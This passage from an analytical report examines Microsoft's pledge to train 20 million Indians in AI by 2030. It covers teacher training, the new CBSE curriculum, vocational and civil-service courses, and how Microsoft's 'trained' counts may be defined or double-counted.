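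The second part is a community in which all two million teachers can learn from one another and gain recognition as they progress. This could keep teachers learning after a short course ends, at little cost to Microsoft, but only if they take part. Membership figures alone would not show whether they do.

Under the third part, which Microsoft calls "capacity", the company and government partners will set up AI Ambassadors, Educator Academies, AI Productivity Labs and Centers of Excellence across the 25,000 institutions. Microsoft has not explained how these differ. Going by the names, ambassadors would encourage and help their colleagues, academies would run courses, labs would give teachers somewhere to practise, and centres would offer more specialised support. Microsoft does say that teachers should get hands-on training, and institutions should be ready, before AI tools enter the classroom.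 Smith and Crampton also promised these institutions "inclusive AI infrastructure", but did not say whether that meant computers, internet connections or software.

The 25,000 institutions could make the target of two million teachers manageable. If each one trained its own teachers and those of seven neighbours, it would need to train 80 by 2030, or 16 a year. Microsoft hasn't said that the programme will work this way, but it would be hard to give two million people hands-on training without local centres.

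The little available information about the training in Delhi comes from two websites for people preparing for civil-service exams. SuperKalam's *Microsoft to train 20 lakh teachers in AI by 2030, launches initiative* describes teachers learning to plan lessons with Copilot. LAEX also lists presentations, posters, student assessments and finding gaps in pupils' learning. But it puts the number of institutions in the programme at 2.1 million, about ten times Microsoft's figure, so its details need some caution.

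If these accounts are right, the Delhi courses mainly help teachers with their own work. Teaching children about AI takes different knowledge. A teacher who can write good lesson plans with Copilot may still be unable to explain how a machine learns from examples. Microsoft says it wants to bring AI literacy and computational thinking into everyday teaching, which would require both kinds of training.

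### What the partners could contribute

Microsoft named six partners or groups of partners and two government websites, but it did not assign them tasks. The last column of the table is therefore inferred from what each one normally does.

| Partner or platform | Role in Indian education | Possible contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Central Board of Secondary Education (CBSE) | National board that sets syllabuses and exams for roughly 30,000 schools | Count the courses towards teachers' professional-development hours |
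| National Council of Educational Research and Training (NCERT) | Develops the national school curriculum framework and textbooks | Match the courses to the textbooks and prepare trainers |
| All India Council for Technical Education (AICTE) | Regulates engineering and other technical colleges | Reach college lecturers |
| National Council for Vocational Education and Training (NCVET) | Regulates vocational qualifications | Give new credentials official standing |
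| Directorate General of Training (DGT) | Runs vocational training for the skills ministry | Reach instructors at vocational institutes |
| State education and skills departments | Run most government schools and employ their teachers | Choose schools and release teachers for training |
| DIKSHA | Education ministry's website for teaching materials and teacher courses | Host courses for schoolteachers |
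| Skill India Digital Hub | Skills ministry's website for courses and certificates | Host courses for vocational instructors |

Reaching the target probably depends most on the states. Even if every CBSE school took part, they would make up only about 15% of the 200,000 institutions. Most of the rest would have to be state-board schools, and states can choose partners other than Microsoft. Assam plans to train 20,000 teachers with IIT Madras, according to The Sentinel's *Assam to Train 20,000 Teachers in AI Literacy with IIT Madras Partnership*. Maharashtra has signed a letter of intent with Google to train more than 400,000 teachers, according to Free Press Journal's *Maharashtra Signs Pact With Google To Train Over 4 Lakh Teachers*.

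NCERT has the authority to shape teacher training across the country, but its network of trainers is new. *NCERT trains 100-plus master trainers to prepare teachers for revised textbooks* (Lalitha, 2026) describes a five-day course that NCERT held with Delhi's state training council in early November. An NCERT official said that NCERT had never created master trainers before. The course's long list of subjects included "digital education" but not AI.

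NCVET's role could affect how useful the credentials are. Microsoft says they will be "aligned to" national frameworks, which is weaker than official approval. A vocational instructor might benefit more from a qualification that NCVET recognises than from a company badge covering the same material.

### The curriculum from Class 3

India's National Education Policy of 2020 called for schools to teach AI, coding and computational thinking. The national curriculum framework of 2023 built on this, and CBSE then wrote a curriculum for Classes 3 to 8. Microsoft's launch statement describes the curriculum as bringing AI and computational thinking into schools "from Grade 3 onwards". But CBSE's *Computational Thinking & Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a presentation for schools, says "CT only — no AI yet" for Classes 3 to 5, meaning that these pupils study only computational thinking.

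These younger pupils spend about 50 hours a year on puzzles, patterns and step-by-step reasoning. Their usual teachers fit the work into mathematics and The World Around Us, a subject that combines science and social studies. CBSE's handbooks follow the order of the textbook chapters, so a lesson on maps might include a puzzle about tracing a path through blocks.

Pupils start learning about AI in Class 6, when they are 11 or 12. CBSE's *Computational Thinking and Artificial Intelligence*, the official curriculum for Classes 3 to 8, suggests 100 hours a year at this stage: 40 for more advanced computational thinking, 20 for AI and 40 for projects that combine subjects. In one project, pupils collect weather data and compare conditions across states.

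The AI lessons explain ideas through familiar objects. The Class 6 handbook uses a pile of exercise books to show the difference between labelled and unlabelled data. The teacher knows whose each book is if it has a name on it, but otherwise has to work it out from the handwriting. Pupils then decide which kind of machine learning suits a task such as sorting spam from other email, without having to write code or train a model. In Class 7 they learn methods for predicting numbers and sorting things into groups, and how an AI system can be biased.

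This design makes short teacher training more plausible, because teachers need to understand only a few concepts and do not have to program. It also requires fewer AI-trained teachers than the two million target might suggest. In Classes 3 to 5, a teacher can follow the handbook without knowing anything about AI. In Classes 6 to 8, computer teachers are mainly responsible for AI and the projects, while other teachers handle computational thinking in their own subjects. Most of Microsoft's two million teachers would therefore learn about AI for their own work or to prepare for later syllabus changes.

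### The rollout during 2026

Preparations ran late. *Students to learn AI, computational thinking from Class 3 starting 2026–27* (Pandit, 2025) reported that the education ministry expected teacher training and materials to be ready by December 2025. The ministry had also arranged for NCERT and CBSE to work through a joint committee, according to Governance Now's *Class 3 kids will learn AI soon*. But CBSE's curriculum cites an article accessed on 26 November, so it was probably still being drafted a few weeks before the deadline.

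On 1 April 2026, CBSE (2026) told its schools to introduce the curriculum in the school year that was just beginning. At the official launch, education minister Dharmendra Pradhan said that teaching modules, teacher handbooks and methods of assessment supported it (Press Information Bureau, 2026). CBSE wrote to schools about the handbooks on 9 April in *Students’ and Teachers’ Resource books for course on Computational Thinking* (2026). At the end of the month, CBSE still listed the AI project guide as "coming soon", although projects account for 40 of the 100 hours in Classes 6 to 8.

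CBSE also made computational thinking and AI the theme of its teacher training for the year, NDTV reported. The main formats are one-day district and regional workshops, which count as six hours of professional development, and half-day expert talks, which count as three. Teachers can also attend online sessions or watch educational videos on television. A computer teacher might have six hours of training before teaching 20 hours of AI, though some will attend more than one event and many will already know the basics.

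In May the ministry's top school-education official, Sanjay Kumar, said that teachers would train during the summer break and start teaching the new material when schools reopened (News On AIR, *NCERT & CBSE jointly introduced computational thinking and AI curriculum*, 2026). On that schedule, pupils would begin a few months after the official start.

CBSE's presentation does not mention Microsoft, and nobody on the ten-member committee that wrote the curriculum is listed as working for the company. Local schools can invite outside experts to give the half-day talks, which is one way Microsoft could contribute. As far as CBSE's published plans show, though, its schools can introduce the curriculum without Elevate for Educators.

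The plans for older pupils changed during the year. In April CBSE announced a course in computational thinking and AI from Class 9, according to Mukherjee's *CBSE rolls out new curriculum with AI course, language reforms*. NCERT released introductory material for Classes 9 to 12 on 23 October. Deccan Chronicle's *NCERT Introduces 20-Hour AI Module For Classes 9 To 12* (2026) describes a course, developed with two IITs, that includes machine learning, data privacy and deepfake detection.

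Six days later, CBSE dropped the subject for that year's Class 9, according to Hindustan Times' *CBSE revises Class 9 curriculum, drops CT and AI modules* (2026). It was the sixth change to the Class 9 scheme in seven months, according to Hindustan Times' *CBSE revises Class 9 scheme 6th time in 7 months* (2026). Patrika's *सिलेबस में फिर बदलाव* (2026) reported that CBSE said the decision applied only to the current batch of pupils and would bring the new subjects into line with its schedule. It also reported that textbooks for two other postponed subjects were not ready. The AI material was ready, but it came out more than halfway through the school year, which left little time to prepare teachers.

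The postponement leaves the curriculum for Classes 3 to 8 in place. But it makes courses for secondary-school teachers harder to plan, because teachers who train for a particular syllabus may have to wait a year or more to use what they learned.

### Objections and replies

Peepul, a nonprofit that works with government schools, argues that large training programmes often favour reaching many teachers over training them thoroughly, that one-off workshops don't build lasting confidence and that many teachers are still getting used to basic digital tools. Peepul runs its own digital training for teachers, so it has an interest in the argument, but CBSE's one-day workshops closely fit its description. Microsoft promises "long-term partnership" with national and state institutions, and its community and local centres could provide the continuing support that Peepul wants. Microsoft has yet to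 publish the details that will determine how much support they provide.

Kumar argues for moving quickly because students and teachers need to be "properly aligned with this technology over the next two to three years", as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India to Roll Out AI Curriculum From Class III in 2026*. Many children already use AI for homework, as CBSE points out, and they will go on doing so whether or not their teachers are ready. That is a good reason to start soon, but a weaker reason to start every class at once instead of beginning with the schools that have trained staff. The Secretariat's *AI Comes To Schools, But Are Teachers Ready?* found education experts more worried about the reform than technology experts, and named trained specialists, infrastructure and cooperation between central and state governments as the main conditions for success.

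The new work also takes up teachers' time. CBSE says there is "no additional load" in Classes 3 to 5 because the puzzles fit into existing lessons. That may be true of the timetable, but teachers still have to read the handbook, prepare unfamiliar questions and attend training. In Classes 6 to 8, the AI lessons and projects take 60 hours a year for each class. If a school has one computer teacher and one class in each of these three years, that teacher would have 180 extra hours of work a year, unless the new lessons replaced existing ones. CBSE calls its hours "indicative" and lets schools adjust them. Copilot could save teachers some preparation time, but Microsoft doesn't claim this in its launch statement.

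CBSE says that children in schools without computers can learn much of the material with paper, puzzles and discussion. NCERT's activities for older pupils can also be done without digital devices, according to The New Indian Express' *NCERT introduces module on Computational Thinking and Artificial Intelligence for grades 9-12* (2026). CBSE and IIT Gandhinagar have also made an eight-part series that explains AI with objects such as matchboxes, described in India Education Diary's *CBSE and IIT Gandhinagar Launch New Season of 3030 Eklavya* (2026), but the series is online, so schools need an internet connection to watch it. Some of the curriculum does need computers, since it expects children in Classes 3 to 5 to become familiar with file management and simple visual coding, and older ones to use AI tools in projects. The infrastructure Microsoft has promised would help with this at 25,000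 institutions, one in eight of those it wants to reach.

Weak reading could be a greater obstacle than missing computers, since many of the puzzles are written questions. Vajiram & Ravi's *CBSE AI Curriculum and Student Preparedness* raises this objection, citing ASER 2024, a large survey of rural children's learning, in which more than half of Class 5 pupils in government schools could not read a Class 2 text. Some of CBSE's exercises use shapes and pictures, which should help, but a child who cannot follow the instructions will struggle with the rest even if Microsoft has trained the teacher well.

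Another objection concerns a company's influence over public schools. CBSE says its curriculum does not depend on any platform, and it recommends free and open-source tools. Microsoft sells software to schools and, if the accounts from Delhi are right, is training teachers on its own assistant. Microsoft's *TRANSFORMING EDUCATION*, a page about its worldwide teacher community, says the company honours some members for "exceptional use of Microsoft tools and resources". It also quotes an Indian principal who moved her schools onto Microsoft 365, the company's office software, and who says it made teachers' work easier.

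Before the launch, Microsoft had worked with the publisher Macmillan on training for teachers and on AI textbooks for Classes 9 and 10, written to match a CBSE course, according to a press release carried by The Week (2025).

At the launch, Smith said that Microsoft wanted AI to preserve "human judgment" and earn the trust of teachers and learners. Microsoft's public partners and the outside organisations behind its credential should help keep the general lessons about AI from becoming product training, but they don't determine which assistant a teacher practises with. CBSE could better protect schools' choice by requiring any course that counts towards professional development to include tools from several suppliers, but its published training plans contain no such rule.

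## Which programmes train job seekers, officials and workers?

Apart from its work with teachers, Microsoft's AI training in India ranges from a year-long, full-time course to one-day classes. The year-long course has a few hundred graduates, so nearly all the millions of people Microsoft reports as trained must have taken shorter training.

### A year at a vocational institute

The most intensive programme is AI Programming Assistant, a course at National Skill Training Institutes (NSTIs), which are run by the Directorate General of Training (DGT), part of India's skills ministry. Students attend 1,600 hours of vocational classes over 12 months, or about 31 hours a week. Applicants must have passed their Class 10 exams, which pupils usually take at about 16, and know basic English, according to the DGT's *AI Programming Assistant Course* (2026). They must also be willing to move for work.

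The course starts with the parts of a computer and goes on to databases, programming in Python and data analysis. Students then study generative AI and machine learning, including systems that interpret images and language. They also learn job-hunting skills and how to use Microsoft's Copilot assistant and Power BI, software for analysing and charting data. They finish with a project of their own, which Microsoft's specialists help them improve.

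The Ministry of Skill Development and Entrepreneurship launched the course in August 2024. Its *Emerging Technologies and introduction of AIs will help reimagine ITIs* (2024) describes a planned 1,200 hours of core teaching, with Microsoft organising about 400 more hours of advanced AI and virtual on-the-job training. Edunet Foundation, an Indian education nonprofit, is the third partner.

Graduates receive a certificate. The official syllabus, the Directorate General of Training's *Artificial Intelligence Programming Assistant* (2023), places the course at level 3.5 of the eight-level national qualifications framework. The certificate is therefore an entry-level qualification, although the course is long and Microsoft calls it a "micro-degree".

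The ministry gave parliament enrolment figures in *Using AI for Skill Training of Youth* (2025) and *AI-Linked Training Outcomes Under Revised Apprenticeship Stipends Norms* (2025). The last row of the table comes from the DGT's 2026 brochure.

| School year | Institutes | Places | Enrolled | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 19 | 504 | 462 | 326 |
| 2025–26 | 22 | not reported | 498 | not reported |
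| 2026–27 | 25 | "300+" | not reported | in progress |

About 71% of the first year's students finished the course. The ministry didn't explain why the other 136 did not. Its count of 326 graduates is lower than the "over 350" students Microsoft had described as trained a month earlier, so the company may have included some who hadn't completed the course. Microsoft also said that 33 NSTIs offered the course, which is more than the ministry or the DGT has listed in any year. India seems to have 33 NSTIs in total.

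The course has added institutes each year but few students. Enrolment rose by 36 in the second year. The 2026 brochure advertises "300+" places, which is fewer than the institutes had at the start unless the actual number is well above 300.

### Jobs after the course

Microsoft reported that almost 90% of students at the Indore institute had found jobs through campus recruitment, in industries from manufacturing to quick commerce (the delivery of groceries and other goods within minutes). This is a good result, but it may describe only 20 or so people, because the average institute had about 24 students in the first year. Microsoft published no rate for the other institutes and didn't say how many of the Indore jobs involved AI. It also claims that training has led to 125,000 jobs or business opportunities, but that figure covers all its Indian programmes.

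In December 2025, a member of parliament asked how the government monitored the long-term employment of people trained in emerging technologies, including graduates of this course. The ministry replied that a sub-committee was looking at new job roles and changing skill needs, but gave no employment figures.

Microsoft published a pay range given by Puneet Sethi, a recruiter at the staffing company Quess Corp. He said the students Quess hires earn 15,000 to 20,000 rupees a month (about $169 to $225), depending on the city, and described them as well suited to entry-level jobs. Graduates who don't want a job straight away can take an apprenticeship or train as vocational instructors, according to *About Course*, a page on the course's website.

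Florence Kiki, from Wokha in Nagaland, in India's far north-east, took the course at the NSTI in Kolkata. For her project, she built an app that helps farmers detect plant diseases and works in local languages. The course led to her current job at a technology company in Kolkata, where she digitises the company's paper records and tries out new apps. The job appears to be less advanced than her project.

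The other two graduates in Microsoft's article had unusual advantages. Elaine Kiruba, who now teaches computing for a nonprofit, already had a postgraduate degree in computer systems. Satyendra Kumar had been the top student at a selective government boarding school and has since founded a sports-technology company and begun a degree at IIT Madras. Both credit the course with helping them, but their results are a poor guide to how someone with only a Class 10 education would do.

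### Shorter vocational courses and the IndiaAI agreement

Microsoft has had to use much shorter courses to reach large numbers of vocational students. Most of these students attend Industrial Training Institutes (ITIs), which teach trades and are far more numerous than NSTIs. When the skills ministry launched the year-long course, it said SkillSaksham, a Microsoft programme in office software and basic AI, had trained more than 8,500 ITI students in the previous session. The next target was 10,000 students at 200 ITIs, an average of 50 at each.

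In January 2025 Microsoft raised that target tenfold in its agreement with the government's IndiaAI programme. The 500,000 people whom the company promised to train by 2026 were to include students, educators, developers, officials and women who run businesses. The Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI and Microsoft join hands to harness Artificial Intelligence’s potential* (2025) gives numbers for some of the work:

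- 100,000 students at 200 ITIs were to take foundational AI courses.
- 20,000 educators were to train at AI Productivity Labs, which Microsoft would set up in 20 government training centres across ten states.
- 100,000 "AI innovators and developers" in smaller cities and rural areas were to receive support through a centre called AI Catalysts.

Even if all these people count towards the 500,000, they make up less than half of it. The third group is also harder to count as trainees, because AI Catalysts was to support its members through hackathons, community events and a marketplace for AI products. Programmers can learn a lot at a hackathon, but it is a competition to build something quickly, not a course. The partners gave no course lengths and mentioned no certificate.

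The agreement also covered work other than skills training, such as AI models for Indian languages and cloud credits for up to 1,000 start-ups. Neither partner appears to have published how many people have been trained under it, although the deadline is the end of this year at the latest.

Microsoft Elevate WAVE, a newer programme for vocational students, has a larger target. The skills ministry and Microsoft launched it to teach AI skills to 200,000 students at more than 1,000 ITIs and all 33 NSTIs, Karra (2026) reported in *Weekly Newsbytes from NSN on Skill Development and Education*. That is about 190 students per institute, compared with 500 per ITI under the IndiaAI plan, so Microsoft is now spreading the training more widely.

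Karra didn't give the length of the WAVE courses, but the introduction to AI that the government developed for all ITI trainees takes 7.5 hours. If the WAVE courses are about as long, a student on the year-long course spends more than 200 times as many hours in class as one of the 200,000 WAVE learners.

### Courses for civil servants

Microsoft intended to train the 250,000 government officers in its 2024 plan through the National Programme for Civil Services Capacity Building, the central government's main training scheme for its staff. Microsoft expected the officers to become more productive and to build better AI-based public services, especially in rural areas.

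The best-documented example is the one-day course that Raghavendra Pratap Singh took in Uttar Pradesh. A day may well be enough to learn to draft letters with a chatbot, but it would hardly prepare officials to judge whether an AI system should help decide who receives welfare. Better AI-based services would require something closer to that kind of judgement.

By June 2026, 807,000 officials had Microsoft credentials. Many of them probably studied online, because teaching them all in one-day classes of 50 would have taken more than 16,000 classes. The small scale of the government's own classroom training also suggests this. By February 2025, the public computing centres in its FutureSkills PRIME programme had trained only 2,994 officials and trainers in AI.

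The government's iGOT Karmayogi platform already offers civil servants online courses, and the minister Jitendra Singh told parliament in March 2026 that building their AI skills was a high priority, according to ETV Bharat's *High Priority Accorded To Building Civil Services' Capacity In AI* (2026). It is unclear how many of the 807,000 officials Microsoft trained learned through iGOT.

### Training through nonprofits and companies

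Microsoft supplies materials and technology to nonprofits, which find and teach most of the people Microsoft reaches through them. To start this work, Microsoft and LinkedIn planned a summit for Indian nonprofit leaders in April 2024, where 2,500 organisations were to learn about the available resources.

Tata STRIVE, the Tata group's skill-training organisation, is one of these partners. Its chief operating officer, Ameya Vanjari, said it would train students in AI and security and connect them with jobs or internships, with opportunities for young women in particular. Neither organisation said in the announcement how many students would take part or how long the courses would last. Help with finding work could make the training more valuable to a job seeker than an online course alone, but it takes staff time for each student.

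Microsoft and two organisations that support rural women entrepreneurs are also working together to train 30,000 members of rural women's self-help groups in AI, according to The Statesman's *Microsoft, Frontier Markets & Saral Jeevan join hands*. Members of these groups save and borrow together. The wider programme, She Leads Bharat: Udyam, aims to support one million women entrepreneurs and reach 100 million rural households by 2030, but only the 30,000 are described as trainees.

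Microsoft also works with companies that have their own learners or members. In January 2025 it announced a partnership with upGrad, an Indian online-education company. In a statement published by Microsoft, upGrad's co-founder and chair, Ronnie Screwvala, said their "U&AI" initiative would cover the practical use of AI at work. He did not specify a course length, certificate or target. Microsoft announced the partnership alongside agreements with a hospital group, a lender and other large businesses, and referred to such companies as customers, so the partnership may be partly commercial.

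Microsoft's agreement with SaaSBoomi, a community of Indian software start-ups, is for people who already work in technology. They would probably gain more from advanced help with building AI products than from a beginners' course. Such training could help India's software industry, but it would reach few of the job seekers and rural learners whom Microsoft emphasises.

### Sixty days for small businesses

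Microsoft and its nonprofit partner Samhita run a 60-day programme for small businesses, which suits people who can't leave work for a year. They teach an average of two people from each of 3,000 firms to use AI in different parts of their business.

The partners presented the programme in New Delhi on 20 November 2026 at an event with the Atal Innovation Mission. The mission promotes innovation and start-ups and is part of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. The mission's director, Deepak Bagla, said that small firms should be able to adopt AI without the usual barriers of "expertise, time and cost", as reported in Webindia123's *Microsoft India and Samhita-CGF launch multilingual AI chatbot for small businesses* (2026). Microsoft is also working with business incubators, which can help firms apply the training.

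The programme runs for 60 days, but that doesn't show how much teaching participants receive. The total would be less than nine hours at an hour a week, or 60 at an hour a day. Reports of the launch don't mention a certificate.

Microsoft and Samhita plan to turn the participants' experiences into a National MSME AI Adoption Playbook (MSMEs are micro, small and medium-sized enterprises). Industry associations, incubators and government bodies could use it to help other firms, so the programme might influence many more businesses than it trains. It's still unknown whether the programme merits that influence because, as Makhana Mornings pointed out, the partners haven't reported how many firms use the new chatbot or whether it has made any of them more productive.

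LinkedIn and the nonprofit Wadhwani AI are offering practical AI training to 2,000 small entrepreneurs in north-eastern India, many of them in handloom weaving, handicrafts and tourism. The programme lasts 12 months, according to Rediff's *Empowering Northeast Entrepreneurs* (2026). Neither LinkedIn nor Microsoft appears to have said whether these entrepreneurs count towards the 20 million.

### e-Shram and the National Career Service

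The 310 million informal workers in Microsoft's December 2025 announcement are potential users of two labour ministry platforms, e-Shram and the National Career Service. E-Shram covers 18 welfare schemes and runs on Azure. Besides the résumé tool, Microsoft is adding AI to both platforms so they can work in more languages, match people to vacancies, predict which skills employers will need and suggest routes into formal employment.

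These features could help people who lack the education or free time to take a course. A construction worker could get a résumé and a list of suitable vacancies without knowing that AI had produced them, but wouldn't have learned an AI skill. If Microsoft counted just 7% of the 310 million workers as trained, it would pass its 20 million target without teaching any of them.

Microsoft hasn't said that it will count the platforms' users towards its pledge. The platforms are linked to training through DigiSaksham, whose course material is on the National Career Service, the government's job portal. A job seeker looking for a vacancy there could also find a course. People who take the course could reasonably be called trained, unlike those who only use the résumé tool.

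The ministry also wants more employers on the site. Labour minister Mansukh Mandaviya welcomed Microsoft's plan to encourage its partners and customers to offer jobs there. This could help people who have finished a course if the employers post jobs for beginners.

### Which programmes could supply most of the 20 million

The table compares the main programmes. The figures for officials and nonprofit learners are Microsoft's counts of people with credentials.

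| Programme | Length | People | What the number means |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Programming Assistant | 1,600 hours over a year | 326 | Completed the first year's course |
| Small-business programme | 60 days, hours not stated | 6,000 | Taking part in late 2026 |
| Microsoft Elevate WAVE | Not stated | 200,000 | Target |
| IndiaAI agreement | Not stated | 500,000 | Target for 2026 |
| Civil-service training | One day in the Uttar Pradesh example | 807,000 | Had credentials by June 2026 |
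| Training through nonprofits | Varies by partner | 1.06 million | Had credentials by June 2026 |

Microsoft measures its pledge by the number of people trained, which gives it little reason to favour long courses. The 326 graduates of the year-long course had about 520,000 hours of classes between them. The same amount of teaching would give 87,000 people a six-hour course each, adding 87,000 to Microsoft's total instead of 326. A graduate of the long course is much more likely to be able to start a technical career, but short courses may be the better choice for office workers who only need to use a chatbot well.

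The programmes with published targets can't supply most of the 20 million. If Microsoft trained 500 people a year on the long course until 2030 and met its targets for small businesses, rural women, WAVE, IndiaAI and the two million teachers in Elevate for Educators, it would reach about 2.7 million people, or less than 14% of the pledge, even if nobody took part in two programmes.

Most of the rest will probably come from short courses that colleges, government departments and nonprofits offer to large groups. This is an inference, since Microsoft hasn't published the total by programme or course length. Students, learners reached through nonprofits, and officials are the three largest groups with Microsoft credentials, and colleges, departments and nonprofits can enrol thousands of people at a time. DigiSaksham could also add millions if the labour ministry promotes it to job seekers, although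 its early numbers were small.

Free online courses that people choose for themselves seem less likely to be enough. By February 2025, 168,000 people had completed at least one of the 157 courses in AI and data analysis on FutureSkills PRIME. Microsoft reported training more than 30 times as many people in 2025 alone.

Open online courses also tend to have low completion rates. The government's Skilling for AI Readiness programme offers short AI courses, and KNN India lists Microsoft among the organisations that helped develop them. Only 29,800 of the 230,000 people enrolled in four of its courses had earned a certificate, according to TelecomLive's *Only 13% of 2.3 lakh enrolled learners in govt’s AI courses certified*. Ministry officials said this 13% was normal for free online learning. At that rate, 20 million certificates would require about 150 million enrolments, so the pledge would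 be much harder to meet if Microsoft counts only the people who finish a course rather than everyone who starts one.

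## What counts as a trained person, and how many are left to train?

Microsoft doesn't appear to have published a definition of a trained person in India. When it announced its targets and results, it set no minimum hours and didn't require learners to finish a course, pass a test or earn a certificate. It also hasn't said outright whether the 5.6 million people it trained in 2025 count towards the 20 million. They probably do, which would leave 14.4 million at the start of 2026, or about 2.9 million a year until the end of 2030, roughly half the number Microsoft reported for 2025.

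### Equip, train, skill and reach

Microsoft describes its work in India with several verbs that ordinarily mean different things.

| Word | What Microsoft applies it to | Ordinary meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 200,000 schools and other institutions | Some contact with the programme |
| Engage | 7.69 million learners by June 2026 | Some contact with the material |
| Train or skill | 5.6 million people in 2025; the two million teachers | Someone taught them |
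| Equip | The 20 million target | They now have the skill |
| Earn a credential | The worldwide goal of 20 million people | They met a stated requirement |

Microsoft uses "equip" and "train" to mean the same thing, although equipping people with skills means leaving them able to do something, and a person can sit through training and learn nothing. When it launched the teacher programme, Microsoft wrote of its commitment to "skill 20 million people" and to "equip 20 million people in India with AI skills". In December 2025 it promised to equip 20 million people, then reported its progress by counting those it had trained, so the stronger verb "equip" doesn't seem to set a higher standard.

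A snapshot of results that Microsoft dates 30 June 2026 gives the best clue to what "trained" means. It lists 7.69 million learners engaged, 5.42 million trained and 4.08 million credentialed, without defining any of the three. The standard for "trained" must fall between the other two, because 2.27 million people engaged without being counted as trained, and another 1.34 million were counted as trained without earning a credential. So Microsoft probably doesn't count everyone who signs up for a course, but it's impossible to tell whether it counts someone who leaves halfway through.

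About 53% of the people Microsoft counted as engaged earned a credential, four times the 13% rate in the government's free Skilling for AI Readiness courses. Part of the difference may come from teaching in colleges and offices, where someone is likely to notice when a learner drops out. Some of Microsoft's credentials may also be easy to earn, or the company may not count the most casual visitors as engaged.

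Earning a credential is a firmer threshold than being "trained", but credentials also vary widely. When Microsoft (2025) set its worldwide goal, it said the credentials would range from basic fluency to advanced technical training. Microsoft says learners on AI Skills Yatra, Microsoft India's self-paced programme, get a badge and a certificate for completing a course, and can get another badge by completing an assessment in which they show what they can do with AI. The assessment badge is better evidence of skill than the course badge, which indicates that someone went through the lessons.

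The programme also includes a contest in which people use Copilot to create a picture of their vision for India. Entrants will have used AI and may have learned something about writing instructions for it. It would be a stretch to call them trained, though Microsoft could reasonably say it had engaged them.

Microsoft is clearer about what it teaches, and divides the training into three levels. Foundational skills include the principles of AI, but also digital literacy and the use of "productivity tools". Applied AI covers using AI in a particular job, such as to diagnose patients. Advanced AI development covers data science and machine learning.

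### Counting the same person twice

Microsoft hasn't said how it counts people who take several courses. If a civil servant takes a one-day class, finishes an online Copilot course a year later and then passes an assessment, Microsoft could record one trained person or three. AI Skills Yatra makes repeat learning easy because it offers courses in Copilot, AI and security at three levels, and people can join or leave at any stage. Microsoft also hasn't said whether Yatra learners count towards the pledge.

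If one learner in five took a second course and Microsoft counted those learners twice, a reported total of 20 million would represent only about 16.7 million people.

Training people more than once can be worthwhile. In its article on the year-long vocational course, Microsoft cited a LinkedIn analysis that found a skill now becomes half as marketable in two years. On that estimate, someone who trained in early 2025 would need at least one refresher before the end of 2030. The refresher would be useful, but it wouldn't reach anyone new.

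Microsoft appears to remove some duplicates from its June figures, since the overall total of people with credentials leaves out the overlap between groups such as students and officials. But it also divides the credentials among its work in education (1.11 million), civil society (1.59 million) and government (1.37 million), and these add up almost exactly to the total. Microsoft may have assigned each person to one area. Or it may have added three lists together, which would count a student twice if they earned one credential from a school programme and another from a nonprofit. To rule out such double counting, Microsoft would have to match names or ID numbers across the records of many colleges, nonprofits and government departments.

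### Learners whom several organisations can claim

Chen reported that Microsoft and the state's IT agency organised the class Raghavendra Pratap Singh took in Uttar Pradesh, and that a social enterprise called AISECT taught it. All three could count Singh as someone they trained. Jui Shrikant Bidaye, the student from Devgad, learned through TechSaksham, which Microsoft runs with the software company SAP.

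The professional-services firm EY (2025) also offers a free AI course with Microsoft, the AI Skills Passport, in English and Hindi. Bhaskar Basu, who leads Microsoft's enterprise partnerships in the region, said the course would "accelerate progress" towards the company's goal, which was then to train 10 million people. Microsoft therefore appears to count people who learn through joint courses, and its partners may count them too.

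Microsoft says it has created 23 AI credentials with government bodies. A learner who earns one through a ministry's website could also be counted twice, in the ministry's statistics and in Microsoft's.

When Microsoft, EY and the skills ministry count the same people, adding up their totals overstates how many Indians have learned about AI. Microsoft's own total isn't inflated by this if the company counts each person once. Shared credit also makes it hard to tell how many people would have had no training without Microsoft.

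### Do the pupils of trained teachers count?

Microsoft plans to expand "AI opportunities" for eight million students, the largest group for which it is unclear whether they count as trained. The phrase "expand AI opportunities" is vaguer than any of the verbs the company uses for people it does count.

Microsoft's 2024 plan already counted people whom others would teach. ThePrint reported that nonprofits were to use Microsoft's resources to "further train" 750,000 learners. But those learners were to receive AI training themselves, whereas a pupil may only have a teacher who once took a course. The plan also included 400,000 pupils whom Microsoft mainly wanted to make more aware of AI, so it has set a low threshold for schoolchildren before.

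If Microsoft counts all eight million students as well as the two million teachers, they could make up 10 million of the 14.4 million people probably left to train. That would leave 4.4 million to come from elsewhere, fewer than Microsoft says it trained in 2025.

### How many people are left

The number still to train depends on whom Microsoft had already counted towards the 20 million when it set the target.

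| People already counted | Left at the start of 2026 | Needed each year, 2026 to 2030 | Finish date at 5.6 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 5.6 million trained in 2025 | 14.4 million | 2.9 million | Mid-2028 |
| Those 5.6 million and the 2.4 million trained in 2024 | 12 million | 2.4 million | Early 2028 |
| Nobody | 20 million | 4 million | Mid-2029 |

Microsoft's wording best supports a figure of 14.4 million people left to train. In December 2025 Microsoft wrote that it was "doubling our commitment of January 2025", and it presented the 5.6 million as progress towards that commitment. If a pledge grows from 10 million to 20 million, the people already counted towards it would normally still count. Microsoft (2026) paired the two numbers again in August when it announced the opening of new data centres in Hyderabad, writing that it was committed to equipping 20 million Indians and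 had "already trained 5.6 million people since January 2025".

The case for counting the 2.4 million people trained in 2024 is weak. In January 2025, Microsoft spoke of training 10 million more Indians, which excludes those already trained. Its results page also describes the 10 million goal as a new responsibility, taken on after it met its goal of 2 million.

There is a stronger case for starting from zero, because Microsoft did that in January 2025. Smith and Crampton wrote that it set the 20 million goal "after training 5.6 million people across India in 2025", which could mean that those people don't count towards the new goal. But Microsoft called the December target a doubling of the existing commitment, and it did not promise to train 20 million additional people.

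The choice doesn't matter much, since even 4 million a year is 29% below the number reported for 2025. These rates assume that "by 2030" means by the end of that year, as Amanda Craig put it at the February summit, quoted by Panda.

The target would be harder to reach if Microsoft counted only people with credentials. There were 4.08 million of them in June 2026, so it would need another 15.9 million in four and a half years, or about 3.5 million a year.

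### The totals for 2026

Microsoft does not appear to have published any total since December 2025 that shows clear progress. In August, eight months after setting the target, it repeated the 5.6 million figure it first reported in November 2025 and its December figure of 125,000 people with new jobs or business opportunities. If it had trained people at an even pace toward the 2030 target since the start of 2026, the total would have been about 7.3 million by August.

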